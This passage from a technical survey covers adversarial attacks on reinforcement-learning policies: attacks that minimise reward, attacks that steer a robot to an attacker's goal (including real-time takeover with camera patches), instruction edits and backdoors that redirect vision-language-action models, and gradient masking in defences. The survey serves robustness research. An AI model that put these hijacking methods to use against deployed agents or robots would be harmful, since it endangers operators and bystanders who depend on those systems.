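$$W(s)=\min_{a\in A_\varepsilon(s)}\big(r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[W(s')]\big),$$

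where $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward and $s'$ is the next state. The attacker first picks the reachable action with the lowest value, then finds an observation that produces it. The second task is a targeted attack, unless the action picked is the one the victim would take anyway, in which case the attacker does nothing.

Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, had reached the same separation by treating the attacker as an agent whose actions are false observations. They show that, for an attacker who wants to minimise return, the value of a false observation depends only on the action it produces. Neither argument requires the victim's policy to be differentiable. A decision tree also has a set of reachable actions, so only the method of searching for the right observation has to change.

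A two-step example shows why the attacker must look ahead. In the first state, the victim can stop and collect 5, or continue to a second state, where it can collect either 10 or 0. Without an attack, it continues and collects 10. The example assumes that the attacker can force any action and that rewards are not discounted.

- An attacker who changes every action makes the victim stop, and the victim gets 5.
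- An attacker who always forces the action with the lowest $Q^\pi$ also makes it stop, because stopping is worth 5 and continuing, with no later interference, is worth 10.
- An attacker who solves the equation for $W$ leaves the first action alone and attacks only the second. The victim gets 0.

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) uses small decision problems like this one to prove that both shortcuts can miss the strongest attack. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example on a grid. The best and worst routes pass through the same square and both move right from it, so an attacker who forces a different action there steers the victim away from the penalty.

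The difference also appears in trained agents. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill, Russo and Proutiere trained an attacker by trial and error against a DQN policy, with a budget of 0.05. It cut the policy's performance by 49.9% on average, while a gradient attack that pushed the policy towards the action with the lowest estimated value cut it by 14.5%. In LunarLander, where a simulated spacecraft lands using continuous actions, the trained attacker cut performance by 17.9% and the gradient attack did not reduce it.

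### What the attacker has to know

To solve for $W$, the attacker needs to know what each action leads to many steps later. If the attacker has the victim's policy, the rewards and the rules by which the environment changes, standard methods can compute $W$ for small problems. Russo and Proutiere's trained attacker needs only the true states and the victim's rewards, but it has to attack over many episodes to learn. That is feasible in a simulator, but hard to do unnoticed against a working power controller.

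Some attacks use the victim's own value estimates, but $Q^\pi$ gives the expected return only if the interference stops after one step. Qiaoben and colleagues call this assumption pessimistic because it underestimates the attacker's later influence. They assume the opposite, that the victim will go on to behave as badly as possible, and base a two-stage attack on this. The attacker first trains a "deceptive" policy to earn as little reward as possible, then uses the victim's gradients at every step to find an observation that brings the victim's action probabilities close to those of the deceptive policy. Broda-Milian and colleagues' worst-action attack has the same structure.

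The first stage requires an environment to practise in, but it can take relatively little training. For Atari games, the deceptive policies took 1 million training steps, compared with 10 to 40 million for the victims. The two-stage attack also lowered rewards more than untargeted attacks did. On Space Invaders, a DQN victim that normally scored 509 scored 0 under the two-stage attack and about 80 under the best untargeted one. On a simulated walking robot, the two-stage attack lowered the victim's return from 4,491 to −30, while the better of two untargeted attacks lowered it to 902.

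Choosing a more harmful target helped only when the attacker's search was good enough to reach it. On BeamRider, with a single FGSM step, a DQN victim scored 308 points under the two-stage attack and 189 under an untargeted attack. With ten PGD steps, it scored 7 under the two-stage attack and 211 under the untargeted one. Against a PPO victim on Space Invaders, the two attacks did about equally well even with ten steps (166 and 172). The Atari scores are averages over only five episodes.

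### When the worst action is out of reach

A second weakness of the two-stage attack is that the attacker chooses the deceptive policy without considering the budget. Suppose the victim can go left, where it normally earns 10 but would lose 100 if it took one disastrous action, or right, where it earns 2. Without an attack, it goes left. The deceptive policy also goes left, then takes the disastrous action. If no observation within the budget can induce that action, an attacker who follows the deceptive policy lets the victim go left and earn 10, when forcing it to go right would have reduced its reward to 2.

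Qiaoben and colleagues' guarantee reflects this limit. Their attack is guaranteed to beat a given rival if the victim's perturbed behaviour comes close enough to the deceptive policy, which may not happen when the budget is small. For the battery controller, reaching the worst action took perturbations ten times larger than merely changing the action did, so this condition can be hard to meet.

Sun and colleagues' attack, called PA-AD, learns the target and its reachability together. It has two parts, a "director" and an "actor". For a deterministic victim with a fixed list of actions, each step goes as follows:

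1. The director looks at the true state and names a target action.
2. The actor searches within the budget for the observation that gives the target the largest lead over every other action.
3. The victim acts on that observation, whether or not the search succeeded.
4. The director receives the negative of the victim's reward and learns from it.

If the actor can't reach a target, the director's reward still depends on what the victim actually did, so the director learns to choose targets that work. Sun and colleagues prove that a perfect director with a perfect actor achieves the lowest possible return. In practice neither is perfect, because the director is a trained network and the actor took only a single FGSM step in the experiments. The actor also needs full access to the victim.

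When the victim samples its actions from a probability distribution, specifying one target action is not enough, because the most damaging reachable change may shift several probabilities at once. The director therefore specifies a direction in which to change the probabilities. Lowering the return is still a targeted problem, with that direction as the target.

Splitting the work this way makes learning much easier when observations are images. The director chooses among at most 18 actions in an Atari game, whereas an attacker trained to output the perturbation directly must choose thousands of pixel values. On Pong, with a budget of 0.0002, PA-AD lowered a DQN victim's score from 21 to −21, the lowest possible. The directly trained attacker, given the same number of training steps, lowered it only to 20, and an untargeted FGSM attack lowered it to −10. The gap is smaller for robots with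 few sensors, and the directly trained attacker did more damage than PA-AD on one simulated runner with 17 sensor readings.

How far an untargeted attack falls short also varies between victims trained for the same task. Li and colleagues attacked a simulated walker with a budget of 0.05. The untargeted attack, which moved the walker's action as far as possible at every step, reduced its return only from 4,662 to 4,507, while PA-AD reduced it to 336. Sun and colleagues attacked another walker with the same budget, and the untargeted attack reduced its return from 4,472 to 2,869, while PA-AD reduced it to 804. A defender who tested only the first walker with only the untargeted attack would have judged it nearly immune. Testing with a single attack can also overstate the robustness of hardened agents. A four-legged robot trained by the alternating method kept a return of 3,765 against the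 directly trained attacker, the kind it had faced in training, but only 220 against PA-AD.

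## Steering a policy over many steps

An attacker may want a specific outcome, such as a delivery drone landing in a particular garden, rather than any outcome that minimises the victim's return. Forcing a single action will rarely achieve this, so the attacker has to influence many decisions in a row, each of which changes what the victim sees next.

### Four goals for an episode

Let $s_t$ be the true state at step $t$ and $a_t$ the action the victim takes there. Over $H$ steps, a targeted attacker might want any of the following:

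| Goal | Condition for success |
|---|---|
| Force one action | $a_t=a^*$ at one chosen step |
| Force a sequence | $a_t=a^*_t$ at every step |
| Make the victim follow another policy $\mu$ | $a_t=\mu(s_t)$ at every step |
| Bring about an end state | $s_H$ lies in a chosen set $S^*$ |

The attacker fixes an action sequence in advance, while the policy $\mu$ chooses each action based on the state the victim has reached. If the environment has no randomness, following $\mu$ from a known start amounts to forcing a known sequence. If a game's enemies move at random, the same actions can lead to different states. The end-state goal allows any sequence that finishes in $S^*$, so the attacker can avoid actions it cannot force within the budget, but it has to know which states the victim's actions lead to.

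An attack that must force an exact sequence of actions fails if any step fails. If each attempt to force an action works 95% of the time, independently of the others, then 40 attempts in a row all work only about 13% of the time, although the action-match rate is still 95%. A missed step matters less if the attacker can make up for it later.

### Why a forced step can come undone

The victim can make up for lost ground too. Consider a robot that keeps to the middle of a corridor. It measures its distance $y$ from the centre line and at each step moves back by half the reading. If the attacker adds $\delta_t$ to the reading, then

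$$y_{t+1}=y_t-\tfrac12\,(y_t+\delta_t).$$

One false reading of 10 cm pushes a centred robot 5 cm off the line. If the following readings are true, the robot corrects itself and is less than 2 mm from the line five steps later. If the attacker instead adds 10 cm at every step, the robot settles 10 cm off the line, where the altered reading is zero. An attacker limited to 10 cm per reading can never push it further than that.

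A policy sometimes has no time to correct a mistake. In *Pong*, a perturbation that turned "up" into "down" as the ball approached made the victim miss, while a perturbation with the ball far from the paddle had no effect on the reward. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) used this example to motivate attacking only at critical moments. Its attack perturbs the input only when the victim scores its best action far above its worst, and then tries to make the victim take the worst. Across five Atari games, attacking about a quarter of the steps reduced the victims' reward as much as attacking all of them.

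### Planning a path to a target state

The same paper introduced the "enchanting" attack, which tries to bring a game to a chosen screen after $H$ steps. The attacker has full access to the victim, a DQN or A3C network, and has separately trained a second network to predict future screens from the current one and a list of actions. Each step of the attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker draws 2,000 random sequences of $H$ actions and predicts the screen at the end of each.
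2. It keeps the 400 sequences that end closest to the target screen, draws new ones that resemble them, and repeats this for five rounds.
3. It perturbs the current screen so that the victim takes the first action of the best sequence, using Carlini and Wagner's method.
4. The victim acts, and the attacker plans again from the screen that results.

The last step is to plan again from the victim's current state, so the attack can recover when a perturbation fails or the game changes unexpectedly.

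Lin and colleagues chose targets without bias by saving a game, playing random actions for $H$ steps and recording the final screen. They then restored the game and tried to lure the victim to that screen. Over horizons of up to about 40 steps, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where several enemies move at random and the attacker's model of the game made less accurate predictions. The attack was therefore limited by that model, not by its ability to force an action. The success rates are hard to interpret at short horizons because screens a few steps apart look alike and the paper does not report how often an unattacked victim ends up near the target.

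### Making the victim follow another policy

An attacker who already has a policy $\mu$ for the desired task does not need the prediction network, because $\mu$ gives an action for any state. *Targeted Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents through Adversarial Observations* (Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, 2019) describes an attack, with full access to the victim, that made a DQN agent follow Rainbow, a stronger successor to DQN. The attack improved the victim's play, which makes it a good test of control because disruption alone would be unlikely to raise the score.

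On Space Invaders, a budget of about 1.5 grey levels out of 255 brought the DQN's score close to Rainbow's. Untargeted attacks generally needed a budget of only 0.2 to reduce a victim to random play. A single FGSM step was enough to move the victim off its preferred action but wasn't accurate enough to make it choose a particular replacement. The victim scored best when more than 95% of its actions matched Rainbow's.

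The attack even worked on a DQN with random weights, which reached Rainbow's score with an attack budget of 5 on Space Invaders and 10 on HERO. Because the network was untrained, all the skill came from the attacker's policy, which chose the actions the network output.

Computing a new perturbation for every frame may be too slow for a live attack, so Hussenot and colleagues also precomputed one constant mask $\eta_a$ for each action $a$. Leaving out some details of how the victim stacks its frames, the mask minimises

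$$\mathbb{E}_{o}\big[-\log\pi(a\mid o+\eta_a)\big]+\alpha\|\eta_a\|_2^2 ,$$

where $o$ ranges over recorded frames and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for a large mask. As in the 2017 attacks by Huang and colleagues, $\pi$ is a smoothed version of the victim's choice. During play, the attacker asks Rainbow for an action and adds the matching mask to the frame.

The masks have to work in situations that the attack creates. A victim that starts to play like Rainbow reaches screens it would not have reached alone, so the training frames came from 25 episodes of each player. The victim also bases its decision on several recent frames, and the attacker will already have altered the earlier ones. The researchers therefore added random noise to the earlier frames during training.

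With the masks, more than 95% of actions matched and the victim again reached Rainbow's performance. However, the masks had no fixed limit on their magnitude. One for Space Invaders was close to zero almost everywhere but changed some pixels by up to 75 grey levels. The researchers judged that a person could play just as well with the masks on screen, but report no test with human players.

#### Learning the wanted behaviour from preferences

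Hussenot's attacker could download a trained Rainbow agent. Nobody is likely to have a ready-made policy for making a factory robot put a part in the wrong place. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RAT*, therefore learn the target policy from comparisons. A person looks at two short clips of behaviour, $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$, and marks the one closer to what the attacker wants. A reward model $\hat r$ is fitted to these answers by assuming that

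$$P(\sigma^0\succ\sigma^1)=\frac{e^{\hat r(\sigma^0)}}{e^{\hat r(\sigma^0)}+e^{\hat r(\sigma^1)}},$$

where $\hat r(\sigma)$ is the total reward over a clip. If the clips score 3 and 2, the model expects the person to prefer the higher-scoring one 73% of the time.

Three networks then train together. An intention policy learns by reinforcement learning to earn the modelled reward. An adversary learns to perturb observations, within a budget, so that the victim's action probabilities match those of the intention policy. A weighting function learns which states matter most for the attack and focuses the adversary on them. The attacker doesn't need the victim's reward, but it does need the victim's gradients, because the adversary's training signal passes through the victim.

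The victims were neural policies for simulated robot arms in Meta-world, a set of manipulation tasks. In the "relocation" tests, the attacker tried to make the arm work at a place away from its proper target, and an attempt succeeded if the object came within 5 cm of that place. In the "opposite" tests, the attacker tried to make the arm do the reverse of its trained skill, such as closing a window instead of opening it. The baselines were PA-AD and the directly trained attacker from the earlier work on lowering returns, both retrained for the new goal. The table gives success rates in per cent.

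| Test and task | RAT | PA-AD | Directly trained | Directly trained, given the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relocation: door lock | 87 | 3.5 | 39.5 | 76.5 |
| Relocation: window | 72.5 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 99 |
| Relocation: drawer | 76 | 0 | 4 | 57.5 |
| Relocation: faucet | 91 | 0 | 4.5 | 66.5 |
| Opposite: door lock | 99 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Opposite: window | 99 | 55 | 20 | 63 |
| Opposite: drawer | 92 | 79 | 63 | 81 |
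| Opposite: faucet | 96 | 32 | 8 | 7 |

The "true reward" in the last column is the simulator's own reward for the behaviour the attacker wanted. RAT beat even the rival given this reward on every task except moving the window. Bai and colleagues attribute the rivals' poor results to drift, in which a perturbed victim visits different states from those the wanted behaviour passes through, so the attacker gets little useful experience. The intention policy supplies a target action at every state, and removing it cut success on four tasks from 81–99% to 0–22%. Removing the weighting function lowered success by 8 to 11 points on two drawer tasks, but made little difference or even helped on two faucet tasks.

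A script that always gave the correct preference replaced the person in these tests, so the figures don't show how well real people could specify a behaviour. The researchers also attacked Decision Transformers, policies that learn from recorded data, making a simulated cheetah run backwards and a walker balance on one foot. They illustrate these cases with images but give no success rates.

### Taking over a robot in real time

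Both attacks depend on a policy that can perform the attacker's task. *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (Yin, Chai and colleagues, 2026) examines an attacker who tries to get such a policy from the victim itself. The victims were diffusion policies, which use camera images to refine random numbers into a short sequence of robot actions. The robot carries out part of the sequence and then takes new camera images.

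Yin and colleagues' baseline, target-policy matching, moves the goal in the scene, records the victim's actions, and searches for an image patch that produces the same actions in the original scene. It failed in all 160 trials, 40 on each of four tasks. They gave two reasons for the failure and tested each in a task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block.

- **The victim cannot demonstrate the new task.** Its training demonstrations all led to one fixed goal. With the goal moved in four different directions, the unattacked victim failed 40 times out of 40 and took nearly the same actions each time.
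- **A fixed reference goes out of date.** Small errors take the robot away from the path on which the attacker recorded the reference actions. To isolate this effect, the researchers used patches that did push in the right direction. When they held one patch in place for 150 steps, the robot drifted steadily off its line. When a person could switch patches, the drift stayed small.

Their alternative gives up on matching a reference. The attacker makes one patch for each of four commands: forward, backward, left and right. The patch for command $c$ minimises

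$$-\sigma_c\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\frac1H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\hat a_{t,d_c}(o,\delta_c)\Big],$$

where $\hat a_{t,d_c}$ is the component of the victim's planned action along the relevant axis and $\sigma_c$ is +1 or −1. In other words, the patch pushes the planned movement as far as possible in one direction, averaged over many recorded images. Each patch covered a quarter of the image, could change pixel values by about a quarter of their range, and took roughly ten minutes to compute on one graphics processor. An operator then watched the robot and held down keys to insert the patches into its camera feed.

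Four researchers acted as operators and reached the attacker's target in all 160 trials. The tasks were pushing the block, delivering a package by simulated drone, navigating a simulated home, and driving a real wheeled robot along a corridor. In the simulated home, the patches shifted the planned action the right way on only 66–70% of test images, compared with about 50% by chance. The operators still succeeded because they could see and correct each error.

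The contrast between 0 and 160 successes exaggerates the advantage of the patches because the baseline had no human operator, and the drift experiment shows that the operator accounts for much of that advantage. The method also requires full access to the policy beforehand and a way to insert images digitally into the camera feed, even on the real robot. Smaller patches gave operators less control. A patch covering 11% of the image still turned the block-pushing robot in the right direction, but operators found the task hard to finish.

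In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The robot reaches different states as the perturbation changes, so while computing the attack, the method runs it and rebuilds the target actions for the states the robot reached. This redirected VLAs to the attacker's task more often than fixed targets did. Ye and colleagues also warn that a lower average error in matching the target actions does not guarantee progress on the attacker's task. A few misses at a critical moment, such as when a gripper closes, could plausibly matter more than many elsewhere.

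### Asking for a kind of outcome

An attack can make a robot fail its own task without making it complete the attacker's. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) measured both outcomes for backdoors, which an attacker plants during training and activates later with a trigger. One existing backdoor made a VLA fail its original task in 94.2% of trials but complete the attacker's task in only 35.6%. Unlike the other attacks here, planting a backdoor requires access to the training data, but any attack evaluated only by its failure rate can have the same gap.

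Some attacks fall between targeted and untargeted: the attacker wants a certain kind of bad episode but not a particular end state. *SABER* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies three such goals: making the robot fail, take far too many steps, or break constraints, for example by colliding with something or using excessive force. Many different episodes can satisfy each goal, much as any of several actions can satisfy an attack with a target group. Failure is the broadest goal and is close to an untargeted attack on the whole episode.

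SABER attacks a VLA by changing only its instruction. The attacker, a small language model, edits letters, words or clauses, up to 200 characters in all, and the VLA then attempts the task in a simulator. The attacker learns from the resulting episode by reinforcement learning, without gradients from the VLA or the simulator. Wu and colleagues trained a separate attacker for each attack goal against one VLA, then tested each one on new tasks with that VLA and five others. The tasks came from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated household manipulation.

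| Goal | Measure | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task failure | Tasks completed | 93.9% | 73.3% |
| Overlong execution | Steps per episode | 184 | 282 |
| Constraint violation | Violations per episode | 618 | 823 |

These averages combine groups of tasks with very different results. In LIBERO-Goal, completion fell from 100% to 51% and violations rose from 272 to 704. In LIBERO-Object, completion fell by only 9 points and violations did not rise. In LIBERO-Spatial, one VLA's violations fell from 476 to 130 under attack. Each VLA attempted only 15 episodes per group, so a single episode changes its completion rate by almost 7 points. Failed episodes may also account for some of the rise in steps, since a robot that cannot finish may keep trying until time runs out.

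Instruction edits can also serve a fully targeted goal. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports successful attacks that changed 3.4 characters on average and redirected the robot's behaviour over the whole episode. Each time the robot planned its next moves, the researchers compared them with the moves it would have planned under the original instruction and under the one the attacker wanted it to follow. For most of the episode, they were closer to the latter. An altered instruction has an advantage over a single altered image because the policy receives the instruction again at every step, while a new view of the scene replaces the image.

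### The environment has no gradient to follow

Even a fully differentiable victim does not give the attacker a gradient for the end state. Let $f$ be the rule by which the environment produces the next state, so that $s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)$. The effect of a perturbation on the next state is

$$\frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial\delta_t}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_t}\,\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial\delta_t}.$$

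Full access to the victim gives the attacker at most the second factor. The first depends on the environment, and the attacker needs it again at every later step. An Atari game takes button presses, which have no derivative, and the attacker has no equations for a real corridor. Contact between objects is a problem even in a simulator with known equations, because a small change can make a gripper slip past a handle instead of catching it.

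This difficulty remains even when the attacker can alter the victim's motor commands directly. *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) considers such an attacker, who wants the victim to reach a chosen goal. The attacker still has to learn by reinforcement learning, using a working copy of both the victim and its environment.

The attacks in this section obtain the missing information in different ways. Lin's attacker predicts about 10,000 action sequences before each forced move, RAT and SABER run episodes in a simulator, and the takeover method relies on a person who can see where the robot is going. None of these methods requires a differentiable victim. Lin's planner could steer a decision tree just as well if the attacker had another way to find an observation that makes the tree take the planned action.

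## What it means for a decision policy to be non-differentiable

An attacker can lack a gradient for two reasons, and each calls for a different attack. The first is that the policy has no useful derivative, as with a decision tree, even if the attacker can inspect the whole tree. The second is that the attacker cannot compute the derivative. For example, a neural network running on someone else's server may have a useful derivative, but an attacker who sees only the network's actions cannot compute it.

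A non-differentiable policy is one whose chosen action has no useful derivative with respect to the observation. The derivative may be zero, may not exist, or may point an attacker in the wrong direction.

### A rule with one threshold

Consider a rule that charges a battery when the price reading $p$ is below 0.30 and otherwise leaves it idle. Write 1 for charging and 0 for idling:

$$\pi(p)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p<0.30,\\ 0 & \text{if } p\ge 0.30.\end{cases}$$

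The derivative is zero at every price except the threshold of 0.30, where it doesn't exist. At 0.31, for example, any small enough change leaves the battery idle. FGSM multiplies the budget by the sign of the gradient, which is zero here, so it returns the observation unchanged at any budget, even though lowering the reading by slightly more than 0.01 would make the controller charge. The derivative is also zero at 0.90, which is 0.60 from the threshold, so the attacker can't use it to learn how far away the threshold is or on which side it lies.

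Estimating the slope from queries has the same problem. If the attacker nudges the reading from 0.31 to 0.309 and 0.311, the controller stays idle both times and the estimated slope is zero. A nudge of 0.02 changes the controller's action, but then the attacker has already found an adversarial example and no longer needs the slope.

When a policy uses several readings, even a larger change to one of them can leave the decision the same. Suppose the controller charges only if the price is below 0.30 and the battery is less than 0.80 full, and the readings are 0.31 and 0.81. Lowering only one reading by 0.02 doesn't change the decision, but lowering both by 0.02 makes the controller charge. An attacker who tests one reading at a time would conclude that neither matters.

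*Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) describes this obstacle for image classifiers. If the attacker can see only the predicted class and not the scores, the attack loss becomes a step function, whether the model is a neural network or a decision tree. For a decision policy, the difference between the two therefore matters only when the attacker can see more than the action.

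### Where the derivative is lost

Any of several steps between the observation and the action can make a policy non-differentiable. An attacker with full access mainly needs to know whether a quantity computed before that step, such as a score, varies smoothly with the observation.

| Step in the policy | Derivative of the action | What is still differentiable |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the highest-scoring action | Zero; undefined at ties | The scores, if a neural network computes them |
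| Drawing an action at random | Undefined | The probabilities |
| Decision tree or lookup table | Zero; undefined at thresholds | Nothing |
| Hand-written rules | Zero where the rule names a fixed action | Any formula inside a rule |
| Rounding the readings | Zero; undefined where the rounding jumps | The scores, as a function of the rounded readings |
| Splitting text into tokens | Undefined | The scores, as a function of the vectors that represent the tokens |
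| Discrete input, such as a game board | Scores have one, but it can mislead | The scores, at positions that cannot occur |
| Tree search or discrete optimiser | Zero; undefined where the best plan changes | Sometimes the values of individual plans |

*Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (2024) distinguishes two ways of choosing an action. Taking the maximum has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, while drawing a sample has no derivative. In both cases, differentiability is lost at the last step, and everything before it can be smooth.

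A decision tree compares one reading at a time with a threshold until it reaches a leaf. The output is constant within each leaf, even if the leaf stores probabilities instead of a single action, so seeing those probabilities does not provide a useful gradient. Averaging hundreds of trees makes the steps in the output smaller and more numerous, but the output is still piecewise constant. Finite differences can then detect a trend if the perturbations are large enough to cross several thresholds.

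A rule such as "if the price exceeds 0.5, discharge at a rate proportional to the excess" has a nonzero derivative above the threshold and a zero derivative below it. An attacker can use the derivative to change how fast the battery discharges, but not to find out how to make an idle battery start discharging.

Rounding and tokenization make a policy non-differentiable at its input. A network that receives rounded readings is still differentiable with respect to the rounded values, so an attacker with full access can tell which readings matter and only has to work out how to push them past a rounding point. Text is harder to attack because no input lies halfway between two words. The vectors that represent text inside the model can vary continuously, but most of their possible values don't correspond to any text.

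Suppose a network reads a game board by representing a black stone as 1, a white stone as −1 and an empty point as 0. Its scores have a derivative with respect to the value at each point, which describes the effect of a small change, such as 0.01. The attacker can only add a whole stone, and the derivative may change sign before the value reaches 1 or −1.

A route planner that searches for the fastest route will choose a 10-minute route over an 11-minute one, and will keep choosing it until an attacker adds more than a minute to its estimated duration. *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers* (2019) points out that this kind of optimisation program has a gradient almost everywhere, but that the gradient is zero. In this small example, the two durations act as scores, so an attacker with full access can use the one-minute gap to work out exactly what change is needed. A planner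 that compares millions of plans, or samples some of them at random, may not have a gap that is as easy to use.

### The same network with and without its scores

Whether a policy is non-differentiable is a poor guide to how hard it is to attack. The earlier three-action policy is a neural policy that takes its highest-scoring action, which is A at the observation (0, 0) and B once $x_1$ exceeds 0.2. The chosen action has a zero derivative at (0, 0), but an attacker who can see the scores can calculate the switching point directly from the gap between the scores of A and B and the rate at which it closes. An attacker who can see only the action sees A at every observation until $x_1$ passes 0.2. Both attackers face the same policy, with the same decision regions and the same smallest successful perturbation.

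DQN game players are of this type, and Huang and colleagues attacked them in 2017 by smoothing their action values into probabilities. Neural policies with continuous actions don't need this smoothing, because their output is already differentiable. But an attacker can still choose a loss whose gradient is zero where the attack starts. For example, the squared distance between the new action and the original one is at its minimum at the true observation, so its gradient there is zero. The attacks on a simulated running robot in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoid this in two ways. One aims at a random action near the original, and the other differentiates the victim's own estimate of how good its action is.

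### "No gradient, therefore robust"

Most well-known attacks follow a gradient, but a model without one is not necessarily safe. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forest* that removing the gradient does protect a model. They trained neural image classifiers and replaced the last few layers with a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote). Carlini and Wagner's attack could no longer compute a gradient through the whole model, and the paper reports a complete defence against attackers with full access.

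The test showed only that one method of search failed. An attacker with full access to a forest can also read its thresholds, which the test did not use. Ding and colleagues also ran attacks that don't need a gradient, and report that the forest resisted them fairly well. But the forest still had adversarial examples. One of these attacks starts from an image of the target class and moves it towards the original, and they note that its success rate is always 100%, so only the size of the perturbation can be compared.

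Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, isolate the error with a thought experiment. If an image classifier that reports probabilities is switched to report only the most likely class, its gradient disappears, but it still misclassifies every image it misclassified before. The distances $d_U$ and $d_t$ depend only on $\pi$, and hiding the scores doesn't change $\pi$. The inference is therefore invalid for any defence that only hides information.

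Hiding information from an attacker makes an attack harder. The hard-label attack by Cheng and colleagues used about 23,000 to 237,000 queries per image on neural classifiers, so using it against a controller would require a private copy of that controller.

Some ways of removing the gradient also change the decision regions. Rounding every reading to the nearest 0.1 makes a reading of 0.52 immune to any increase below 0.03. It also turns a change from 0.549 to 0.551 into a change from 0.5 to 0.6, which is fifty times as large. Whether the rounded policy is more robust depends on where real readings fall, not on its zero derivative. Replacing a network with a tree also changes the decision regions, and the missing gradient doesn't by itself show that the tree is more robust. In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) show that small perturbations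 easily fool ordinary trees, though they acknowledge that the lack of smoothness might make trees seem safer than networks.

### Gradient masking

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. Its example is replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training example. Neither this classifier nor Ding and colleagues' forest has a gradient, so the original definition covers both. Ding and colleagues, however, present their forest as something different because it has no gradient to hide.

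An experiment in the same paper separates masking from robustness. It trained networks to recognise handwritten digits while exposing them to adversarial examples, then attacked each network twice with FGSM, once using the network's own gradient and once using a substitute model's. With training perturbations of 0.15, an attack of 0.3 succeeded on 10% of digits using the network's own gradient and on 39% using the substitute's, so the network still had errors that attacks using its own gradient often missed. With training perturbations of 0.3, the figures were 0.9% and 1.3%, so the improvement at that budget was mostly real.

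Masking became a central concern after Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for image classifiers. A leading machine learning conference had accepted all nine that year, and their designers had tested them against attackers with full access but offered no proof. Seven turned out to depend on masking. The three researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, keeping to the perturbation budgets that the designers had chosen. They sort the causes into three kinds:

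- **Shattered gradients** don't exist or are wrong, for example because the defence rounds its inputs.
- **Stochastic gradients** change from one run to the next because the defence is random.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** shrink to almost nothing or grow without limit in very long computations.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of binary digits that show which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The designers' own attack left a classifier of small photographs with 50% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 0% by substituting a smooth function for the encoding when they computed the gradient. A second version, which the designers had also trained on adversarial examples, fell from 80% to 30%, below the 47% of a network trained the same way without the encoding. The masked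 gradient had produced weak adversarial examples during training, and the network had learned to resist only those.

Targeted attacks also succeeded. Another defence transformed images before classifying them, for example by reducing the number of colour levels. Against its strongest transformation, Athalye and colleagues made an ImageNet classifier output a randomly chosen target class every time.

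They list five results that should make a tester suspect masking:

1. A single gradient step does better than many.
2. An attack without access to the victim's gradient does better than one with it.
3. The attack fails on some inputs even with an unlimited budget.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
5. A larger budget doesn't bring more successes.

In the extreme case of a decision tree, a gradient attack never leaves the starting point, so its success rate is zero at every budget. Gradient attacks can also fail on models that contain no step function. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked an ordinary neural network that classifies images of ballots. With a budget large enough to turn any image into any other, one iterative attack still left the network with 16% accuracy, although an optimal attack would have reduced it to zero.

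The third sign is less reliable for targeted attacks on policies. With an unlimited budget, an untargeted attack should always succeed if the policy takes more than one action, but a targeted attack can fail even without masking, because the policy never chooses the target. The absence of all five signs also doesn't rule out masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a defence that passes the checks even though its apparent robustness comes from masking.

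### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

Masking can also arise unintentionally. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) notes that learning algorithms seem to produce it fairly easily when trained to resist attacks. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in networks that had never been exposed to attacks.

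Identical networks were trained in two ways to classify images. Supervised training gave the network the correct label for each image. Reinforcement learning treated the network as a policy that makes one decision: the image is the observation, the label is the action, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Half of the answers during reinforcement learning were random guesses, and training took 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 100 for supervised training. All the attacks were untargeted, and the attacked networks remained fully differentiable up to the final choice of label.

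The table gives the percentage of images that a six-layer network still classified correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Attack | What the attacker used | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.7 | 88.5 |
| PGD, L2 budget of 7 | The victim's gradient | 5.0 | 55.8 |
| PGD, L∞ budget of 8/255 | The signs of the victim's gradient | 13.4 | 15.8 |
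| APGD-CE, from AutoAttack | The victim's gradient, with a stronger search | 15.4 | 16.7 |
| Transfer, L2 budget of 7 | The gradient of the supervised network | – | 8.3 |
| Square Attack | Queries only | 11.6 | 12.0 |

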